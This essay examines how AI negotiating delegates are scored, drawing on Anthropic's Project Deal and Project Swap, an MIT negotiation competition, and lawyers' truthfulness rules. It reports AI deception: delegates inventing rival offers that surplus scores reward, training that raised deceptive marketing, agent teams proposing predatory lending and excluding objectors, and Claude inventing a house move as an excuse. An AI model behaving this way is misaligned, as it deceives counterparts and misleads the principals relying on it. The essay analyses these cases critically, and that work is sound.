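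Principals lost little when their delegates cooperated in a low-stakes office book swap. Whether a delegate that accepted a second-choice book was faithful depends on whether its principal would have minded, which the score doesn't measure. Anthropic's researchers seem aware of this. According to Realtid, they compare delegates with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI delegates may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the delegate has understood its client.

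## How a surplus score treats a delegate that holds back

Suppose two delegates each negotiate the designer's contract with the same client, who would pay up to $10,000. Delegate A invents an offer from a rival firm and gets $9,800. Delegate B stays truthful and gets $9,200. Since the designer's reservation value is $8,000, A has a surplus score of 0.9 and B has 0.6. An evaluator who goes by the score will recommend A, even if the designer would earn more in the long run with B.

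### Counting the next job

The surplus score covers only the contract under negotiation. Suppose the client might return with more work that would bring the designer a surplus of $2,000, and that the chance of this is 30% after dealing with A and 70% after dealing with B.

| | Delegate A | Delegate B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $9,800 | $9,200 |
| Surplus on this contract | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| Surplus score | 0.9 | 0.6 |
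| Chance of later work | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Expected surplus from later work | $600 | $1,400 |
| Expected total | $2,400 | $2,600 |

B now leads by $200. More generally, B is the better choice when

(p_B − p_A) × F > s_A − s_B

where p is the chance that the client returns after each delegate, F is the surplus from the later work and s is the surplus on the current contract. The right-hand side is the $600 that B gave up. The left-hand side is the expected return on giving it up, which here is 0.4 × $2,000, or $800.

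Under the formula, if B raises the chance of return by 0.4, the later work has to be worth more than $1,500 to justify the lower price. If the later work is worth $2,000, B has to raise the chance by more than 0.3. F covers everything the client might bring, including recommendations to other firms.

An evaluator can calculate the surplus from the contract but has to guess the chances of return, and a modest error in that guess can change which delegate comes out ahead. If the true chances were 0.4 and 0.65, B's restraint would be worth only $500, and A would be ahead by $100.

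The guess depends heavily on whether the client finds out about the lie. Suppose a client who doesn't find out returns 70% of the time, as after dealing with B, and one who does never returns. If d is the probability of discovery, the lie costs the designer 0.7 × d × $2,000 in expected later work. That exceeds the $600 gain only when d is above about 43%. The table's 30% return rate would require a discovery rate of about 57%, which is high for a single remark about a competitor.

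Adding later work to the score would therefore help B against a delegate that lied clumsily, but one that lied carefully would still outscore B. A developer who trained on the extended score would reward concealment as well as price.

### Treating honesty as a limit

A designer who would not lie for any amount of money does not need this calculation. Such a designer treats honesty as a side constraint, so the evaluator should discard A's result before comparing prices. B then wins even if the client is retiring and nobody would ever have discovered the lie.

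Liu defines v* as the best value a faithful delegate could achieve. If an evaluator also requires honesty, and concludes that no truthful delegate could have got more than $9,200, B's surplus score rises from 0.6 to 1.0, as it should. But A's score also rises, to $1,800 divided by $1,200, or 1.5, unless the evaluator removes the proceeds of A's lie.

The evaluator might instead give any deal won by lying a score of 0, the same as an impasse. A delegate that could have reached an honest deal then loses the score from that deal if it is caught lying. But a delegate that expects no honest deal has nothing to lose by lying, because it scores 0 whether it walks away honestly or is caught. If the evaluator catches only 80% of lies, a lie that would otherwise score 0.9 still scores 0.18 on average.

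To discourage lying, the surplus score must rate a detected lie below an impasse. Deducting a fixed sum of money fails on large contracts, where the gain from lying can exceed the deduction. The surplus score avoids that problem because an agreement can score at most 1, as long as v* is a true ceiling. If 80% of lies are detected, scoring each detected lie below −0.25 would give lying a negative expected score on a contract of any size. If only 20% are detected, that score would have to be below −4.

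An average score could hide lies. A delegate that lied in one negotiation out of fifty and did very well in the others would still have a high mean. A designer who regards honesty as a limit would want to know about that one negotiation, so the evaluator should report the number of lies beside the average.

### When holding back ends the negotiation

B still got a contract, but a truthful answer sometimes loses the deal altogether. The usual rule of scoring an impasse as zero then adds to the penalty.

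Suppose the client asks whether the designer can finish by Friday, but the designer needs until the following Wednesday. Delegate A promises Friday and closes at $9,200, for a score of 0.6. Delegate B gives the true date, the client hires someone else, and B scores 0. A delegate that insulted the client or forgot to reply would get the same score as B.

The designer might rank the two delegates differently. If there is a 70% chance that the client remembers B's honest answer and returns with later work, B's failed negotiation has an expected value of $1,400. If the missed deadline ends the relationship, A's contract is worth $1,200, less any refund the client demands.

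These zeros also widen the gap between the two delegates' averages. If an honest answer loses the contract in two of ten negotiations like the designer's, B gets 0.6 in eight and 0 in two, for an average of 0.48. A lies in all ten and averages 0.9. The gap is then 0.42, compared with 0.3 when both delegates always reached a deal.

A good reason to score impasses as zero is that a more generous rule would hide how useless a delegate is if it walks out of every difficult negotiation. But an evaluator who reads the record can usually tell whether a delegate lost the deal by giving a true answer or by refusing to move on price.

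A surplus score needs a separate rule when no truthful deal is possible. The best value that a truthful delegate could reach, v*, then equals r, and the formula divides by zero. An evaluator could give the delegate full marks for walking away, or leave the case out of the average and report it separately. Scoring the case as zero would count walking away as a failure, even though it is the only right answer.

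### Rewarding the task that can be measured

So far the score has only ranked delegates that already exist. When a developer uses it in training, it also affects how they behave.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem with human workers in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a worker spends a hours on a task the employer can measure and b hours on one the employer cannot. The employer pays w for each hour's worth of measured output. If the worker finds the two tasks equally tiring, the worker's gain is

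w × a − C(a + b)

where C is the cost of the total effort. Moving an hour from the second task to the first leaves the total effort unchanged and earns the worker an extra w. For any w above zero, a worker who cares only about pay will therefore abandon the unmeasured task. Raising w makes the problem no better, since it increases the reward for the wrong division of effort.

A worker on a fixed salary has no reason to prefer a measurable task to one that is hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay, and an employer can ask a salaried worker to divide that work sensibly between the two tasks. If both tasks matter enough, the best bonus for the measurable one can be zero.

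Training affects an AI delegate much as wages affect how a worker divides the working day, even though the delegate has neither, because the developer strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores, including successful lies.

In the model, this happens only when the two tasks compete. If the client checks every claim and breaks off talks at the first false one, honesty helps the delegate get a good price, so training on price also encourages honesty. The danger is greatest when the counterpart can't check claims, which is also when the designer is least likely to discover false ones.

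Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested this kind of pressure on language models in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained models to write sales pitches preferred by simulated customers over competing pitches. Sales rose by about 6% and deceptive marketing by about 14%, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

The result supports the worry about A, although a simulated audience is easier to exploit than a client in a negotiation. The customers were language models choosing between finished texts, and they could not ask the seller for proof or take their next order elsewhere. A regular client can do both, which would remove some of the reward for deception, but only for claims the client can check.

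### Business and ethics scores side by side

An evaluator can at least reveal such trade-offs by scoring the same work twice. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, did this for 12 simulated tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*.

Ten of the tasks asked for a consultant's proposal to a company. The researchers modelled each on a real case of a US federal agency taking action against a business. One grading model scored the proposal's business value, using criteria from consulting competitions. Another scored its ethics against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The researchers gave every task both to a single AI agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web search intern.

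In one task, a bank wanted to increase its margins through new loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, which it considered predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes. The team planned a campaign, in stages, aimed at customers in low-income areas. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) gives the scores:

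| Loan task | Business | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Team of agents | 0.8 | 0.35 |

A bank that saw only the business column would readily choose the team. Much like B after giving the true delivery date, the single agent held back and got almost no credit for it on the measure the client had asked about.

Because outright refusals earned perfect ethics scores, the researchers checked whether refusals explained the whole difference. On the original scale of 1 to 7, single agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than teams did. Without the refusals, the lead was still 2.27 points, so most of the gap came from what the agents proposed when they took on the job. Human raters judged 74 proposals without knowing which system wrote them, and also rated the teams' work as less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale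 from 0 to 1.

No one told the teams to ignore ethics. According to Shen and colleagues, managers broke the work into narrow tasks, and constraints they did not write into a task tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles emailed their concerns to the others, but agents with narrow roles ignored these emails and then left the objectors off later ones.

A delegate built from several agents could lose the designer's unstated interests in the same way, without anyone deciding to disregard the relationship with the client. The agent that drafts messages might have the information that the client gave the designer a first job, while the agent that calculates counteroffers has only the prices.

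With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics deficit in the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05, on the scale from 0 to 1, and their business advantage shrank from 0.55 to 0.06. This suggests that much of the older teams' extra business value had come from proposals that a more careful agent would not make, just as A's $600 gain came from lying.

The improvement did not carry over to every task. A team writing software to recommend news articles could attract more views by including fake news. Its ethics deficit stayed at 0.14 with the newer model. The researchers also found no general gap between single agents and teams for OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in teams.

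None of the tasks was a negotiation, and the researchers chose them because profit conflicted with ethics. The tasks show how a good business score can conceal a poor ethics score, but an ordinary sale of a bicycle may involve no such conflict.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's two trial markets give some evidence from real people of what a delegate loses by holding back. In Project Deal, the December 2025 market in which 69 employees traded belongings through Claude, a participant named Mark gave the kind of instruction the designer left out. He told Claude that he wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" because he would be trading with coworkers. He also hoped to help other people take up hobbies. Another participant, Brian, told his delegate to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

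A surplus score would penalize Mark's delegate for every dollar it conceded, even though, by Mark's own account, some of those concessions would get him what he wanted. The delegate knew about his relational and reputational interests only because Claude had asked about negotiating style before the market opened.

The version of the market that determined who received what had more than 500 listed items and produced 186 deals. The median price across all four versions was $12.

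Anthropic found no clear benefit from Brian's approach of asking for aggressive bargaining. Claude read the interviews and identified the participants who had asked for it. The likelihood that their items sold differed from other people's by an estimated 5.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After allowing for that, the advantage fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, which could also easily be due to chance.

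If aggressive bargaining gained nothing extra, Mark's delegate gave up nothing by being pleasant. The right-hand side of the break-even formula would then be zero, so any improvement in his colleagues' goodwill would justify the gentler style.

The figures are too imprecise to establish that. For buyers, the reported estimate and its p-value of 0.778 imply a 95% range from about $3 less to $4.50 more per item, and a $3 saving would be a quarter of the median price. The participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for an aggressive delegate may have owned different things or valued them differently, as their higher asking prices suggest.

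The comparison between models is more reliable because Anthropic assigned the models at random in two versions of the market. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 completed about two more deals than those with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less.

The participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a split that could easily arise by chance.

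A surplus score would have shown the difference, but it would not have captured other behavior. One employee's delegate offered a free day with her dog. Another delegate was slow to answer and eventually explained that "life got busy with moving into my new place", a move that Claude had made up. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a person chatting online, and cites such inventions as a risk of running a market like this without further safeguards.

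One delegate gave another a false excuse on its principal's behalf, an invented house move, with no money at stake. The excuse was harmless, and the people and the dog did meet. The visit had no price, so a surplus score based on price could not reflect either the pleasure of it or the false excuse.

### Project Swap

The second trial was the book swap among 201 employees, which Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes as a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Participants in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their delegates then pitched and traded the books on an open trading floor.

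Anthropic later re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. This fixed a weakness of Project Deal, where the instructions depended on which participants had asked for them. Ruthless delegates led cooperative ones by only 0.02, compared with the 0.12 gained by switching from Haiku to Opus.

The meaning of the 0.02 depends on who ranked the books. According to Clubic, the score used the ranking Claude drew up for each employee. The employees also ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic used those rankings to check how well Claude had understood their preferences. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs.

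Ten books form 45 pairs, so Claude put about 27 in the order the person would have chosen. Tossing a coin would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation and attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to what the delegates did not know about people's tastes.

A delegate could therefore score well by pursuing the wrong book. Suppose it refuses to swap a detective novel for a history of Rome because Claude ranked the novel higher. If that pair is typical, there is a 39% chance that its principal would have preferred the history. The cooperative delegates' loss of 0.02 is based on Claude's estimate of people's tastes. Measured by their actual preferences, the loss was probably smaller, because some swaps that looked like sacrifices would have given the principal a book they liked more.

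The 0.12 for the stronger model likewise measures how much better Opus was at getting what the delegates believed their principals wanted. Part of that advantage would disappear if the beliefs were wrong, and a stronger negotiator with a mistaken brief might just be better at getting its principal the wrong book.

### What the two markets left unmeasured

Both trials help estimate one side of the break-even formula, the amount a delegate gives up by being considerate, which seems to have been small in these two markets. Neither helps estimate the other side, because neither measured what happened to relationships afterwards. Project Deal's survey covered how satisfied people were, how fair the deals seemed, which set of goods they preferred and whether they would pay for such a service. Anthropic does not report whether Mark's colleagues came to think of him as nice, or whether anyone avoided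 trading with Brian again.

The setting would also make any such effect hard to detect. The participants already knew one another as colleagues and would keep working together whatever their delegates did. They knew Claude was bargaining for them, so they may have blamed Claude for a low offer rather than the person it represented. The goods were mostly cheap, and Anthropic says it did not make Project Deal especially competitive.

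Neither trial compared lying with telling the truth. Brian asked for low opening offers, which a truthful delegate can make. Nobody tested how much a delegate could gain by inventing a rival buyer for the snowboard, or how a colleague would react on learning at the handover that the buyer never existed. The 30% and 70% chances in the freelance designer's example would have to come from following real clients after the contract is signed, because a client can stop calling after the first job.

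## Warm and dominant negotiating styles

To stay on good terms with the client, the designer might tell the delegate to be friendly. Researchers commonly describe negotiating style on two scales. *Warmth* is how friendly and empathic a negotiator is, and *dominance* is how assertive and controlling. A negotiator can be high on both, like a salesperson who takes an interest in a customer's family but firmly refuses to lower the price.

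Five researchers, most of them at MIT, ran the largest test of the two styles in AI delegates, a competition in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail, and a version of the paper appeared in PNAS in 2026.

### The MIT competition

The 278 entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. They came from around the world, mostly through LinkedIn and negotiation courses, and nearly a third reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience. The researchers told them that an agent would be judged on how much value it claimed for itself, how much it created jointly with its counterpart, the impression it left and how few messages it needed. Entrants therefore had a reason to care what the other side thought, unlike a developer who looks only at price.

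In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. After seeing how their agents had done, 197 entrants submitted a final version, which negotiated the sale of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers told the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the entrant's advice.

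Another model, GPT-4.5, then rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance, scoring each from 0 to 100. One researcher separately rated a fifth of the instructions. The two sets of ratings agreed well, at 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In the chair sale, the buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120, and the seller could sell the chair back to the shop for $40. An agent's value claimed was the difference between the agreed price and its own fallback, or zero if there was no deal. In the two contract negotiations, each agent earned up to 3,500 points for the agreed terms, or 500 for an impasse. Value created was the sum of both sides' points. The counterpart agent also filled in the Subjective Value Inventory, though this doesn't establish how far a language model's answers can stand in for a person's.

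### What warmth and dominance were worth

The table, calculated from Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates, shows the difference in value claimed between two agents that are 50 points apart on one scale and equal on the other. Differences marked "ns" are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Task | 50 more warmth: all negotiations | 50 more warmth: agreements only | 50 more dominance: all negotiations | 50 more dominance: agreements only |
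|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table sale | +$6.00 | −$6.00 | −$1.00 (ns) | +$0.50 (ns) |
| Chair sale | +$3.00 | −$1.00 (ns) | +$3.00 | +$4.00 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points (ns) | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points (ns) | +10 points (ns) |

For comparison, the average agent claimed about $28 in the chair sale and 1,900 points in the rental contract.

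Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Between 25% and 37% of negotiations ended in impasse, depending on the task. Agents that scored 50 points higher on warmth had agreement rates about 11 percentage points higher in the three final tasks and 19 percentage points higher in the table sale. When they reached a deal, warm agents got worse terms in three of the four tasks.

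Dominance helped agents claim more in the chair sale and in the employment contracts they signed. It made no detectable difference to the agreement rate in the three final tasks, but in the table sale, deals were rarer when the agent's counterpart was more dominant. MIT Sloan's press release *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth and often drove its counterparts away. The release's lesson needs qualifying, because in these estimates a lack of warmth went with more impasses in all four tasks, while dominance did so only in the table sale. The agent also had problems besides its tone. In one negotiation, it refused to sell the chair for less than $140 to a buyer who had just mentioned the shop's price of $120.

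Warmer agents also created more joint value, by signing more contracts rather than finding better trades. A 50-point increase in warmth was associated with 338 more points of joint value in the employment task and 522 more in the rental task, but there was no detectable difference among negotiations that ended in agreement. Nearly every signed employment contract was worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together, compared with 1,000 for an impasse.

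Of the results, the counterparts' ratings come closest to measuring a relational interest. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rose with warmth by about a quarter of a point in the chair sale and half a point in the other tasks. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, however, they rose by no more than 0.02. Counterparts rated agreed chair sales at about 5.7, and the overall average implies that they rated impasses at about 3.4. The ratings mostly reflected whether the negotiators had reached a deal.

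Warmth also benefited the other side more than the agent's own. In the table sale, 50 points of warmth brought the agent $6 on average and its counterpart $13.50. In the rental contract, the counterpart gained about 325 points. A surplus score omits the counterpart's gain, but a designer who wants the client to do well would count it.

An agent can rank high on one measure and low on another. One agent that manipulated opposing agents into revealing private information ranked second for value claimed but in the bottom 12% for counterparts' ratings.

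### Counting the negotiations that fail

A warm delegate can look better than a cold one on one average and worse on another. Suppose each handles ten contracts like the designer's, where any price from $8,000 to $10,000 suits both sides. The cold delegate closes five deals at an average of $9,400, while the warm one closes eight at an average of $9,000. Clients rate every deal 5.7 and every impasse 3.4, roughly as the counterparts in the chair sale did.

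| | Cold delegate | Warm delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average surplus score, agreements only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average surplus score, all ten | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average client rating, all ten | 4.55 | 5.24 |

The average over all ten is the agreement rate times the average over agreements. If the cold delegate closed one more contract at the same price, it would average 0.42 and overtake the warm one.

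A designer choosing between the two delegates should look at all ten negotiations, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. The average over agreements alone can mislead as a measure of bargaining skill, because the two delegates reached agreement with different clients. Suppose five clients are easy and three are difficult, and the difficult three walk out on the cold delegate. The warm delegate might get $9,360 from each easy client, nearly as much as the cold one, and $8,400 from each difficult client. Its average over agreements would still be 0.50, but almost all of its apparent weakness would come from three extra deals that each left the designer $400 better off.

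The same effect may explain some of the money that warm agents seemed to lose in the competition. Comparing agents only on counterparts with whom both reached a deal would help separate this effect from real concessions.

Evaluators need the agreement rate as well as the average result of completed deals. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating models, reports the two separately. In one of its examples, GPT-4o-mini is selling to a buyer who would pay up to 51.6. The seller's minimum is 30.9, but the model opens high, quits quickly and gets nothing. A delegate like that could still have an excellent average over the few deals it made.

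The value of warmth also depends on how much both sides lose in an impasse. In the chair sale, any price between $40 and $120 beat both sides' fallbacks, so every impasse was a loss. Where no acceptable deal exists, as in a tenth of Liu's scenarios, a style that keeps both sides talking is less useful and might lead a delegate to accept bad terms. Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, also says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however rudely it is treated. A client with a deadline tomorrow might therefore sign with a curt delegate and hire someone else next time, which the competition could not have detected.

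### Did warmth cause the better results?

Entrants chose their agents' styles, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways. Entrants who thought to mention rapport, for example, may also have written more careful instructions. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to analyse its role, priorities, limits and counterpart before making an offer. It came first for points and second for counterparts' ratings. In its private notes for one chair sale, it listed a positive relationship with the buyer as a secondary objective. Vaccaro and colleagues' main estimates account only for warmth and dominance, so the estimated effect of warmth would include the effect of any careful preparation that tended to accompany it.

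At the other extreme, an entry called Loser had the full instructions "Be the worst negotiator possible". It scored 0 for warmth, so its failures made cold agents look less effective. One entry out of 197 makes little difference, but it shows that a low warmth score did not always mean a ruthless strategy.

The ratings also mixed style with technique. GPT-4.5's definition of warmth included advice on how to raise the counterpart's subjective value, which was also one of the outcomes. Its definition of dominance included advice on opening offers and on using one's alternatives, techniques any competent negotiator needs.

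Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in money or points across individual negotiations. But a small advantage adds up over hundreds of negotiations. The $3 difference in the chair sale is about two-thirds of the standard deviation between agents' averages. Entrants do not seem to have noticed this advantage. Warm agents did better in the preliminary round, but entrants then made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

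Experiments in which researchers set the negotiating style give better evidence of cause. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes varying warmth and dominance systematically, because AI agents can hold a persona more consistently than people can. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) varied emotions, telling buyers or sellers running on five language models to negotiate angrily, happily or in other moods while keeping their economic limits the same. Angry buyers rarely reached a deal, and happy buyers reached the most. Sellers conceded most on price under anger and least under happiness. The instructions therefore produced the same trade-off between terms and agreements as in the competition. Anger is harsher than a lack of warmth, though, and in Anthropic's book swap, ruthless and cooperative instructions led to nearly equal results.

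All of these counterparts were language models, which can tolerate behaviour that would offend a person. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes an exchange in which a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $350 and a Gemini seller asked for $375. The buyer then offered less than $350 and still got a deal. A human seller would probably have taken the lower offer as an insult or a mistake.

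### Warm messages between people

Friendliness can be expensive when people bargain with one another over a price. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (Jeong, Minson and colleagues, 2019) compared a "warm and friendly" style with a "tough and firm" one. In a field experiment, the researchers posed as iPhone buyers on Craigslist and won larger discounts with tough messages. They then had pairs of people bargain over an antique sugar bowl in a laboratory. Warm buyers paid 15% more on average, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022).

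Jeong and colleagues held the first offers constant and tracked the concessions that followed, which makes it easier to separate the effect of wording from the effect of asking for less. The same offer in firmer language drew a better counteroffer. A passage quoted by JD Supra, a legal news site, suggests this is because people who try to be warm do so by becoming more polite, and their counterparts then see them as less dominant.

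The warm buyers paid more, but their counterparts reported no more satisfaction or enjoyment than those who had faced tough buyers. Jeong and colleagues' 2017 poster describes a further study in which 103 people read warm and tough messages from the laboratory negotiations and predicted how each would be received. They expected the warm writers to be better liked and to get better prices. A designer who tells a delegate to be friendly may well expect the same.

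These findings conflict less with the MIT competition than the headlines suggest. In the competition's table sale, warm agents also got worse prices when they reached a deal, and came out ahead only because they reached more deals. An agent's instructions affected its offers as well as its wording, so some of those extra deals may have come from more generous offers. More surprisingly, both projects found that friendly wording did little to improve the counterpart's opinion of a completed deal.

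The sugar bowl negotiation differs considerably from the designer's contract because its buyers and sellers had no later work to protect. A regular client who is used to friendly emails might also take sudden firmness as a sign that something is wrong. The study would also benefit from independent replication. Francesca Gino is one of its four authors, and it is listed on Many Co-Authors, a site where her co-authors disclose whether she was involved in collecting the data for their joint papers and can explain decisions about retraction.

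There is less evidence on how people respond to an AI delegate's style. Vaccaro and colleagues also let people negotiate against the competition's agents, and 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations when the preprint appeared. That is about eight for each of the 197 final agents, and the researchers estimate that a reliable ranking needs at least 100 per agent. A preregistered experiment described by the Program on Negotiation randomly pairs people with one another and gives some of them live AI suggestions in a warm or dominant style. Assigning the styles at random avoids the competition's problem of self-selected entrants, but a person still decides what to send.

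### A friendly manner and regard for the other side

*Personality engineering with AI agents* describes warmth as how much a negotiator attends to, values and nurtures the counterpart and the relationship. The competition's ratings recorded only whether the instructions emphasised friendly behaviour, regardless of its purpose, so they could not establish warmth in this fuller sense.

An agent called Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to put rapport above everything else, to ask about the counterpart's life, sympathise and give compliments, and to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. In one negotiation it sold the chair, with a small cushion included, for $126 to a buyer who had already found a similar chair for $120. The buyer thanked it for the cushion. Ignoring the cushion, the seller's surplus score would be 86/80,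 or about 1.08, because it won more than the entire gain available to the two sides.

Mr. Nice Guy, another agent, also scored 95 for warmth but only 20 for dominance. It sold the same chair to a different buyer for $80, halfway between the two fallbacks. The warmth scores did not show which agent shared the gain and which took all of it. Mr. Nice Guy's kindness was also partly an act, because its instructions told it to behave "as though you're not thinking of your own gain".

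The designer's delegate could do the same thing to a regular client. Suppose the client's colleague falls ill and the client needs the work by Friday. A warm delegate might say how sorry it is, ask how the rest of the team is coping, learn that nobody else can do the job, and double the price. A curt one might answer, "Friday is fine. Same price." The curt delegate shows more regard for the client, even though the conversation is less pleasant. *The Dark Side of Rapport* found that rapport made human agents more willing to behave unethically, which is another reason to assess warmth separately from regard for the client.

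A delegate's manner can still matter to its principal. Mark, who told Claude in Project Deal that he wanted colleagues to think of him as nice, had a reputational interest in how his delegate spoke. A designer would be embarrassed by rude messages sent in their name, even if the terms were generous. So an evaluator could reasonably give credit for courtesy. But courtesy alone and a firm price are both poor evidence of whether a delegate has protected or damaged a relationship.

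The competition also can't show whether negotiators benefit from respecting a relationship, because each negotiation was a single encounter. Vaccaro and colleagues note that repeated dealings could strengthen or change the effect of warmth. The buyer and seller of a used chair have little left to do after the sale, but the designer's contract begins weeks of work, during which the client can approve drafts promptly or dispute every invoice.

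A better experiment would vary manner and conduct separately. Some clients would deal with a friendly delegate and others with a curt one. In each group, half the delegates would exploit the client's emergency by doubling the price, and half would keep to the normal price. The researchers would record which clients came back. If more returned to the curt delegate that kept its price than to the friendly one that doubled it, the designer would have good reason to write less about tone in the delegate's instructions and more about what it may take advantage of.

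## Refusing to deceive the counterpart

Suppose the designer's delegate is friendly but firm on price, and the client asks it whether anyone else has made an offer and what the lowest acceptable fee is. The designer has no other offer and would accept $8,000. The delegate could avoid saying so in several ways, and people who would never invent a rival offer may see nothing wrong with some of the others.

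### Lying, misleading, bluffing and keeping silent

*Lying* means saying something one believes is false so that the other person will believe it. *Misleading*, sometimes called paltering, means using a true statement to create a false belief. *Bluffing about one's limit* means pretending that the worst terms one would accept are better than they really are. *Keeping silent* means leaving the counterpart to find out or guess.

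| What the delegate does | What it might write to the client |
|---|---|
| Lies | "Another firm has offered $9,800." |
| Misleads with a true statement | "Another firm got in touch about work last week." (It was a $500 job, which the designer turned down.) |
| Bluffs about the limit | "The designer can't go below $9,500." |
| Keeps silent | "I don't discuss other clients or minimum fees. The price is $9,500." |

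The last message is honest even though the designer would take less. Asking for $9,500 doesn't imply that the designer would refuse $9,000, and any client who has haggled knows that.

The bluff is harder to classify. It fits the definition of a lie, because the delegate knows that the designer would go below $9,500 and wants the client to think otherwise. But people who bargain often expect each other to exaggerate their limits, so an experienced client will be skeptical of the claim. The same client has much less reason to doubt a claim that another firm has made a specific offer.

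Honesty doesn't require a delegate to reveal its principal's limit. Revealing it wiped out the surplus in Liu's scripted test. But declining to answer can also reveal information. If the delegate mentions rival offers whenever they exist and declines to answer whenever they don't, the client will soon work out what a refusal means. To prevent this, the delegate would have to decline every time, even when the designer has a real offer that would help.

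Existing scores don't always reflect lies told to the counterpart. Liu says one of a delegate's duties is to make no false factual claims on the principal's behalf, but the published results don't cover false claims to the counterpart. A delegate could therefore invent a rival offer and still get full marks for faithfulness.

### What lawyers may say

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that U.S. states adapt and adopt. Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer representing a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The lawyer must also disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality prevents it.

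The official comment on the rule narrows what counts as a fact. According to the comment, accepted conventions in negotiation mean that people ordinarily don't take estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. In a column for the District of Columbia Bar, Todd concludes that the rule "permits a degree of guile".

The Legal Ethics Project applies the comment to a lawyer buying a company for a client who will pay up to $15 a share. An expert has valued the shares at $15. The lawyer would like to say that the company is worth only $10 a share and that $12 is "all I will offer". The comment's wording seems to cover both remarks. It would not cover a claim that the expert had valued the shares at $10.

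The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) describes a similar example from the bar association's ethics committee, in which an employer's lawyer overstates what a benefit would cost, knowing that the true figure is $20 per employee. The committee regards this as a false statement of material fact, whereas a remark about a party's willingness to compromise normally isn't one. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* does not allow a "specific, verifiable false claim".

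By these standards, a lawyer for the designer could say that the designer won't go below $9,500 but couldn't invent an offer of $9,800. The lawyer could also say nothing about other offers, since Kansas Courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients* says that a lawyer generally has no duty to inform an opposing person of relevant facts. The true but misleading remark about another firm is riskier, because North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* says that partially true but misleading statements can amount to misrepresentation.

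The Kansas comment also covers a lawyer who repeats someone else's statement that they know is false. If the designer told the delegate to mention a rival offer, and the delegate knew from the designer's emails that no such offer existed, a human lawyer in its place would not be allowed to repeat the claim.

Model Rule 4.1 applies to lawyers, not to software or freelance designers, but general fraud law covers some of the same statements. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly invented a rival's offer to get a higher rent.

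### Is a bluff a lie if everyone expects it?

The best-known defence of bluffing is Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Harvard Business Review, 1968). Carr compared business to poker. A player who bets heavily on a weak hand deceives the others, but nobody calls the player a liar, because everyone at the table has accepted that people bluff. He borrowed the British official Henry Taylor's idea that a falsehood stops being one when all sides understand that nobody expects the truth. Carr thought an executive who never bluffed would give up opportunities the rules allow and bargain at a heavy disadvantage.

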